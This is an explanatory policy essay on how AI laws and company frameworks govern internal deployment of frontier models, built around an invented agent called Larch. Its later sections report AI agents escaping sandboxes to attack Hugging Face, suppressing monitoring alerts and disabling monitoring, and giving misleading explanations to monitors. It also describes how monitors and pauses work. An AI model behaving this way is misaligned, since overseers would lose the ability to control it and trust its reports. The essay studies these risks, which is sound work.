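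Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, more cautiously calls the Act's coverage of internal deployment an open question. Kwon and Casper's interpretation relies heavily on an earlier paper by Pistillo, so the agreement between the two analyses on many points is not independent confirmation. Pistillo also considers whether the Act might apply because a system's user is established in the EU or because someone uses its output there. In that case, a company that ran Larch only in California could still have duties under the Act if its Paris office used the code Larch wrote. Both analyses predate the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act.

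Developers who sign the European Commission's Code of Practice must assess and reduce severe risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The Code applies only to models that the Act covers, so a company that plans to sell Larch should follow it from the start, while one that plans to keep Larch in-house permanently could argue that the Code never applied.

Signatories must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and Kwon and Casper think this duty applies even if the developer never releases the model. The detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results is due only when the developer places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper infer that, for models a company keeps internal, European regulators would mainly see its general safety framework. That inference fits poorly with their reading of Recital 97, since a model that counts as placed on the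 market should also need the detailed report.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that total in about 116 days. The law's strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

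AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. Larch's developer would deploy Larch by giving access to even one paying customer, but not by giving METR access for safety tests.

A public version labelled "experimental" would also count as deployed. Google gave that label as its reason for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, but it would not excuse a developer from publishing the report SB 53 requires, if the model was large enough for the law to apply. The report is due by the day of deployment and must cover the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators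 were involved.

Other duties begin before deployment. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it secures unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that are reasonable at the time.

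New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and a rewritten one on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The rewrite brought the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines "deploy" the same way but differs in several other details.

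| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes how the company "approaches" each risk | Describes "in detail" how the company "handles" each risk |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state agrees to |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe one occurred |
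| Registration | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state |
| Employees who report dangers | Legal protection and an anonymous internal channel | No equivalent rules |

The registration and whistleblower entries draw on Kwon and Casper's comparison. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* adds that New York exempts academic research and dropped a proposal for outside audits.

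Developers must report critical safety incidents even before release, but both states define the term narrowly. Theft of weights or loss of control counts if either causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, generally meaning a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

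If a foreign government stole Larch's weights, the theft alone would therefore not be a critical safety incident. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face may not have been one either, since it caused no known injuries and the known damage was far below $1 billion. That depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that met the last part of the definition.

### What "extensively" means

Both states require a company's framework to cover how the company reviews risks and safeguards before deciding to deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that whether use is extensive could depend on how long or how often staff use the model, how closely the company has connected it to other systems, or how much the company relies on its work.

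Under these readings, Larch's use becomes extensive on different dates. One engineer first uses it to fix real code, forty use it a week later, and by the end of the month it launches training runs. If the test is whether Larch can change important systems, its use might be extensive on the first day. If the test is reliance, its use might become extensive when forty engineers would have trouble working without it. If "extensively" means use by most of the company's thousand employees, Larch could be launching training runs before the review is due.

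The lack of a definition for "extensive use" leaves a smaller gap than Kwon and Casper suggest. The term appears only in the passage about reviews, while the duty to send summaries to the state covers assessments of any internal use. A company also has to follow its own framework. If the framework defined extensive use as use by more than 50 employees, the company would have to carry out its review before giving a fifty-first employee access. The company could still choose a weak definition or none.

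New York's new office for frontier AI has the power to make rules, so it could clarify the term. California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed updates to the definitions of frontier models and their developers by 1 January 2027, but this requirement doesn't cover "extensively" or "deploy". California also requires a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define what makes a modification material.

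### The proposed federal act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced AI to take part. The department could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system.

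The bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Its definition of a covered developer is broader and includes anyone who develops advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Kwon and Casper think this arguably covers a company that builds a system only to automate its own research. Such a company would have to take part in the programme, but if it refused, the deployment ban would not stop its employees from using the system.

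The bill would give officials deeper access than the state laws do, since California and New York receive only summaries. But it would give them little leverage over a developer that had no plans for release. A ban on deployment might even encourage developers to keep systems internal to avoid examination by officials.

### One research agent under each law

Suppose Larch's developer has revenue above $500 million and offices in California, New York and Paris, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. In 2027 it trains Larch with more than 10²⁶ operations and tests it in a sandbox. Engineers in all three offices then use Larch every day to write the code that trains its successor. The company does not plan to release Larch.

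| Step | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Article 2(8) probably excludes the work, though the Code covers development if the model is in scope | Follow a published framework, secure the weights, report critical incidents | The same, after registering | Provide code, data and weights on request |
| Isolated testing | As for training | As for training, even if an outside evaluator takes part | The same | As for training |
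| Daily use by staff | Duties on general-purpose models may begin, but lawyers disagree | Review risks before "extensive" use, and summarise any assessments of internal use | The same | No new duty |
| First paying customer, if the company changes its mind | Duties on general-purpose models clearly apply | Publish a transparency report | The same | Ban applies if the company has not complied |

The largest disagreement concerns daily use in the EU. The company's lawyers might first argue that engineers are still testing Larch, so Article 2(8) excludes their work. A regulator could reply that the company now depends on the code Larch writes. Article 2(8) also does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, and work on the company's actual training code looks more like real-world testing than a sandbox exercise.

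The lawyers might next argue that Larch counts as scientific research under Article 2(6), but this argument is weak because the company built Larch for general purposes and intends to sell its successor.

The company's best argument is probably Recital 97's exception for purely internal processes. Nobody outside the company uses Larch, and the engineers could write the training code themselves, as they did before. The regulator would answer that training the next model is essential to the company's business, whoever writes the code. The outcome could depend on whether "essential" refers to the process or to Larch's contribution to it.

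In California and New York, the two sides would disagree about when the review should have taken place. Both would agree that the company must keep the weights secure throughout, whether or not it releases Larch.

### Reasons for research exemptions

Some exemption for research is necessary. If a law required a complete safety assessment before anyone could run Larch, nobody could do the tests that the assessment depends on. Recital 25 of the EU Act also gives respect for the freedom of science as a reason to exclude systems built only for research. Kwon and Casper accept that careless rules could burden legitimate researchers and discourage useful experiments.

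Lawmakers may also want to spare smaller organisations. California's legislature said it wanted to track the most advanced AI without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. SB 53 limits the burden mainly through its computing and revenue thresholds, so the developer of a small model can benefit without calling its work research.

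These reasons support exempting isolated tests, but not a research agent that engineers rely on every day. Such an agent is hard to classify because one activity can be both research and work. When Larch writes training code, it does a job the company needs and also produces data that the engineers can use to improve Larch.

Kwon and Casper discuss two ways a law could set when duties begin without asking whether a system is research. Duties could begin when a company relies on a system's work, connects it to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. This follows the risk closely, but officials would have to trust the company's description. Duties could instead begin once a company has used a set amount of computing to run a model. Officials could check that more easily, but the threshold might catch a harmless model that summarises thousands of documents and miss a dangerous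 one that runs only briefly.

### Assessments that go out of date

Kwon and Casper also object that the laws rely too much on assessments at fixed times. Internal models can change quickly, so a model described in a summary sent to California in January might be very different by March.

The EU's Code partly deals with this by requiring a developer to update its report on a model when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has access to more tools. However, the developer decides which changes are material. The state laws also let a company set its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures.

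Suppose Larch succeeds at 10% of a set of hacking exercises in January, and each week of training adds two percentage points. The company treats an increase as material only if it is at least five points. If it compares each version with the previous week's, it never finds a material change, even though Larch succeeds at 36% of the exercises after 13 weeks. If it compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, it finds a material change in the third week. A regulator could fix much of this problem by specifying which version a company must use for comparison.

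### What regulators can find out

Kwon and Casper's most serious criticism is that officials may not know which internal models exist. The Department of Energy's proposed power to demand weights would be little use if the department didn't know which company to ask. New York's register will list developers but not their internal models.

Officials also can't easily check what companies tell them. The two states require summaries but not the test results behind them, and neither law provides for independent checks. An incident report may describe a failure well but include little about how the company normally uses the model. Kwon and Casper set out several options without recommending any one of them, including a requirement to submit the underlying evaluation data as well. They do call whistleblower protection essential, because employees may be the only people who know that a company has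 broken the rules.

Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, so Kwon and Casper slightly overstate when they write that internal deployment produces none of the outside signals, such as user reports, that public models do. But a victim can report only an attack it notices, and no outsider would have noticed if the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own computers.

### California's suit against OpenAI

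On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of its Civil Code on public nuisance. Neither law was written for AI or depends on whether a company has deployed a model.

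A public nuisance is roughly an unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares, such as the use of a clean river. A factory can create one before it sells anything. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing likewise endangered anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

The complaint challenges the practice of giving prototypes lighter safeguards. It alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" when it trains and experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested models in secure environments with constant oversight, and that it did not follow its own policies. If OpenAI promised secure testing and did not provide it, the promise itself could be unlawful, so the state can accuse OpenAI of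 misleading the public without having to prove that every prototype needs a product's safeguards.

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening pages do not cover how serious these cases were, and many could have been harmless. Still, the public knew about far fewer incidents in detail. Many of these cases might fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so the state might never have learned of them from the reports that law requires.

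The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. The subpoena, a legal demand for information, let the state ask about internal tests without first showing that OpenAI had deployed anything. But the complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding details about all the incidents it knew of, as CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) also reports. The complaint says OpenAI supplied only some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

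OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office. Similar problems at other companies could help OpenAI argue that it met the usual standard of care, but they don't show that its precautions were adequate.

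The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosed behavior is closer to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident than the Hugging Face attack is, because it concerns a developer's control over its own models. The state would still have to show deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

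Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models, test them in secure environments, and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. He also wants OpenAI to pay $2,500 for each violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. It would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, but $2.5 billion if it counted misleading statements to a hypothetical one million customers. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more to the company than the smaller penalty.

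Other states have also relied on general laws. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announces a letter from several attorneys general, who say OpenAI's actions may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. In the announcement, Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday warns about powerful systems "released without sufficient safeguards", but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had never released.

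The California case had only just begun in November 2026, and the state has yet to prove its allegations. A win for Bonta at trial would not bind other courts, but an appeal court that upheld it could establish that developers in California owe the public reasonable care during testing, regardless of the AI statutes' rules on deployment. If OpenAI won because the court found no nuisance or deception, the state would have to rely more on SB 53, which keeps summaries confidential and defines incidents narrowly.

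## How AI developers set safeguards by stage

California's law requires large developers to follow a safety framework but lets them write their own, so the precautions for a prototype depend heavily on each company's rules. Until 2026, those rules dealt mainly with release.

### Frameworks built around release

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. Before an AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) described it as a guide to the safe deployment of its most advanced models. Kumari explains in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that developers traditionally checked models before release to see whether they would produce harmful content or dangerous instructions. Such checks suit a chatbot, which can do little harm until somebody reads its answers.

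The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for "Critical" capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines these as capabilities that could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, and "High" capabilities as those that could make existing routes more dangerous. OpenAI applied these levels to biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It put long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards in a separate research category because they did not yet meet its criteria for full tracking. Both capabilities mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of their tests and attacked Hugging Face.

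Companies' policies have always covered development as well as release. The elements METR says they tend to share include commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready, and a timetable for tests, which can include tests during training.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, shows how OpenAI's written rules had developed by May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. It covers models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. It also includes protections for unreleased weights. But its risk levels for loss of control, apart from those for AI self-improvement, were still exploratory, so OpenAI had not yet settled how to measure that danger.

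### OpenAI's changes in August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) states that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI said it acted on this because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

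OpenAI already monitored its employees' use of frontier models and its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but not every training run and test in which a model used tools. The new rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use with tools for Astra. The monitoring is meant to detect unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

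If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff at once. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue. The rule applies based on a model's abilities and connections, regardless of whether OpenAI plans to release it. It doesn't cover a small experimental model, which is what supporters of lighter measures would want.

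OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The 20% applies only to running those models, not to OpenAI's whole computing budget. If the developer of Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, spent $100 million a month on computing, including $30 million on running monitored models, monitoring would add $6 million, or 6% of the original budget. OpenAI says the percentage varies substantially between kinds of work. A spokesperson said the estimate reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

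The delays may have been a greater burden than the monitoring. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Many other Astra experiments had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, with safety and alignment research going first. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers could not continue until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

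Strict rules did slow research, which supports part of the case for lighter measures. But OpenAI was adding many of the safeguards to systems already in use, so the August delays may be longer than the same safeguards would cause in a system designed for them.

### Safety cases for training runs

In late September, OpenAI called for safety documentation on every frontier reinforcement learning run. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate a training run, and investigations when a model misbehaves.

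For Larch, the developers might argue in the documentation that another month of training is acceptably safe because Larch can't reach the internet, staff would notice if it did, and they could stop it before it caused serious harm. Each claim needs its own evidence. Failed attempts by a strong model to escape the sandbox would support the first claim, surprise drills the second, and a timed shutdown the third. A reviewer who rejects one claim can judge how strong the argument is without it.

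The evidence can also become outdated during training. If Larch becomes much better at hacking halfway through the month, the escape tests no longer show that the sandbox will hold. OpenAI's governance framework already requires staff to record foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their reasons for accepting a risk. For a training run, one such condition could be the model reaching a set score on a hacking test, which would automatically pause training.

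### Separate rules for research, staff and the public

Under OpenAI's November policy, a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment.

| Stage | How people use the model | Where most of the protection comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in sandboxes | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work | The model's alignment, limits in the surrounding system, and live monitoring |
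| External deployment | Customers and the public use it | Alignment and limits in the surrounding system, with monitoring in most settings |

OpenAI's reason for the difference is that it cannot yet rely on a model's alignment during training, so it restricts what the model can reach. It now holds that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, to test whether the isolation can contain them. An employee's assistant could hardly work under such restrictions, so protection has to depend increasingly on the model's own behaviour and limits on its permissions.

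The review between stages addresses the problem Larch illustrated earlier, where a model drifted from experiments into daily use without anyone deciding to deploy it. Under OpenAI's rules, fixing a bug in the company's real code counts as practical work, so Larch would need a review first. The policy is less definite about who checks such decisions. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review them, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

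OpenAI has published some evidence that the new monitoring works. It replayed the activity from July with the expanded system in place. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it expanded the system.

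On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration mistake. This was a better test because nobody had planned it. Monitoring, the second layer of protection, flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Isolation had also failed in the spring, but that time unauthorised connections went on for weeks.

IT之家 reports that OpenAI can halt further output from a research workload within 35 seconds once somebody gives the order, but deciding to give it can take much longer. In August, OpenAI was aiming to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding something worrying, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An hour could therefore pass before a pause, which is a long time when hundreds of agents are working at once.

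Evidence about alignment is harder to obtain than evidence about alarms. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation, so researchers have to generalise from a limited set. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might fear. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. Such tests can therefore help OpenAI compare two versions of Larch, even if they don't show how often either would misbehave in real use.

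The UK's AI Security Institute shares OpenAI's general diagnosis. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) argues that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks now appear during development. The institute wants to help developers agree on better practices rather than impose requirements, though these practices could later become formal standards.

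### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has relied on published risk reports since a rewrite in February 2026. The April report covered Claude Mythos Preview, which employees were already using widely. These reports let outsiders criticise the company's reasoning about internal use, but don't by themselves slow anything down.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to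 keep it safe. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Anthropic is using the delay in pretraining its next model to protect model weights better and improve alignment, which makes sense to do before pretraining creates the new weights. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic now requires its most sensitive models to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. It has moved dozens of technical employees into safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the vulnerabilities were or how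 many remain.

Smaller experiments continue during the delay, and Amodei acknowledges that they will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and separately limited internal use of one model while it finished testing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The limit on internal use is most relevant to prototypes because it applies even when only the company's own staff use the model.

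Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help build more capable ones. The wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. Once Anthropic judges such a model safe for internal use, staff may use it for safety and security research during the 14 days. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it.

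The wait matters more as development gets faster. Suppose all work on Larch's successor stopped during the wait. If each model normally took six months to build, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8%. If AI assistance had cut the cycle to 60 days, the same wait would lengthen it by 23%, and a 60-day wait would double it. If each model helped to build the next, a company could complete at most 26 successive models a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and four with a 90-day wait, however fast it worked.

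In practice the delay would be shorter, because people and older models could keep working on the successor. Under the rule, people could also disagree about which models advance the frontier, much as they could disagree about which changes to a model are material under the EU's Code.

Amodei's proposed law would reach much further inside companies than current laws do. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model and again before employees began using it. Government bodies, or independent organisations they license, would test the models, and officials could block the training, internal use or release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. This would close a large gap in the bill before the US Congress, which would stop an uncooperative developer only from deploying a system outside the company. Amodei would also let states set stricter rules in many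 areas and keep companies liable for carelessness even if they complied with AI regulations.

OpenAI's leaders responded within hours. UA.News reports that Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems could exceed human intelligence. Such limits would restrict a model's abilities at every stage, but they would require an agreed way to measure those abilities.

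### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers differ in how much they regulate internal use. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before it releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities. It extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. These internal reviews resemble OpenAI's review between stages but cover fewer kinds of risk.

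Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, allowed limited internal access to models too dangerous to release. If a model reached the "high" risk level, Meta would rely on limiting access to a core research team while it worked on reducing the risk. If the risk was "critical", Meta would stop development and allow only a small number of experts to use the model.

xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, relied more on test scores, such as limits on how often a model may answer dangerous requests or give dishonest answers. These tell a company something about a chatbot's behaviour with the public, but much less about what an agent might do with access to the company's own code.

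All three documents predate January 2026, when California began requiring large developers' frameworks to cover catastrophic risk from internal use. Kumari says that Google combines automated tests with specialists who try to get past a model's safeguards, but notes that much of the industry's testing is still done in-house.

### Keeping the strongest models internal

If a company can't make a powerful model safe enough for the public, it could keep the model for its own staff. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating this option when Axios reported their concerns on 24 November.

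Sources told Axios that some internal models hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* relays their claim that the systems were difficult, and at times impossible, to control during tests. One researcher said that models smarter than people would be able to "trick us successfully".

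With more than two dozen sources, the concern is unlikely to come from just a few unhappy employees. But the sources were anonymous, and their accounts include no failure rates or test details. A model that occasionally gives a misleading explanation in a deliberately difficult test is a different problem from one that staff can't control in daily work.

Keeping such a model internal would prevent misuse by customers, give researchers time to study it, and limit the number of people affected by any fault. These benefits matter most if the main danger is that strangers could get help with an attack. Neera Tanden, a former adviser in the Biden White House, argued that companies should not release technology they can't control.

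Her argument supports withholding the model but leaves open what the company should do with it afterwards. Anthropic's spokesperson, quoted by IBTimes UK, replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and added that Anthropic might delay its own work despite the expense. The reply fits the evidence from July, when most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. If a model deceives the people monitoring it, giving it to engineers who build its successor may be one of the most dangerous ways to use it.

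An internal-only policy could also make the company less careful, since no customers or outside researchers would be finding faults. It could widen the gap between private and public models. A cautious version would therefore need to limit internal use as well. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Separate company rules cover internal use.

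### Whether strict rules protect large companies

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, accuses Amodei of proposing rules that would benefit the leading AI companies. He argues that if the rules cover only frontier developers that can afford large legal teams, those developers will write the rules and shut newcomers out. He also objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never addresses how to control the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) takes its title from his verdict on the plan.

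Amodei's principles would not apply to most companies. Mynavi News describes them as aimed at developers whose models are at or near the frontier, so a company that makes video tools would fall outside them unless it also built such a model. Some of the costs would also scale with the amount of computing monitored. If monitoring takes 20% of the computing it covers, a small developer would spend less on it than OpenAI.

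Le Pogam's objection is stronger for a company that is about to catch up with the leader. The company would first face the legal and testing requirements when it became a serious competitor, and complying doesn't cost less for a company with less revenue. A waiting period could also help the leader stay ahead, because a challenger that made a sudden breakthrough would have to wait before using it to improve further. Lawmakers could reduce the cost of complying by paying for the required tests. The delay is harder to avoid, because any rule that slows rapid progress will also slow a company that is catching up.

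Anthropic's own delay is some evidence of sincerity, because the company chose to accept a setback, as OpenAI had when it paused training in the summer. Amodei calls six weeks substantial in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is less clear whether Anthropic's owners lost money. The company had gone public only 11 days earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though many things can move a share price in a day. A company can also benefit from a good rule, so Anthropic's motives don't determine whether the rule is worth having.

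A regulator that can stop internal training could act too slowly, favour one company or give in to political pressure. Amodei wants officials to follow clear procedures when they block a model, but the published accounts of the plan do not answer this objection specifically enough. The law would also need to set time limits for decisions, require written reasons and allow a quick appeal, or a company might wait months for permission to run a harmless experiment.

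### Lighter rules or different ones

Under OpenAI's current rules, a frontier research model may lack refusals that OpenAI would require in a product, but it must be isolated more strictly, so the rules are better described as different than as lighter. Anthropic's waiting period restricts the use of a new model in research on successors, whether or not customers can use the model. The rules are lighter for small experimental models, because OpenAI's monitoring requirement starts at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier. This arrangement is close to what the evidence supports, provided the companies apply their rules as written.

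Outsiders have checked only some of what the companies report.

| Claim | Source | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| How the agents behaved in the July attack | OpenAI's records | Researchers from METR and Redwood investigated |
| How fast Anthropic's models are improving | Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews | METR made its own estimate |
| Monitoring costs about 20% of the computing it covers | OpenAI | None reported |
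| The new monitoring would have caught the July escape in about 30 minutes | OpenAI's replay | None reported |
| OpenAI's safeguards would detect covert misbehaviour | OpenAI | Apollo Research is assessing this |

METR's estimate independently supports Amodei's concern about speed, although Anthropic invited METR in and supplied the data. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believe that help from AI is a large part of the reason.

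The evaluators OpenAI admitted in November may test some of the other claims. ITPro reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Apollo will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether hard tests can get them to try, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo will also report which questions it could not assess.

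The answer on internal use may already be unfavourable, since OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Apollo will have to judge whether the agents meant to deceive anyone or were just removing an obstacle to their task. Either way, OpenAI's rules for internal deployment depend heavily on monitoring that the models have sometimes turned off.
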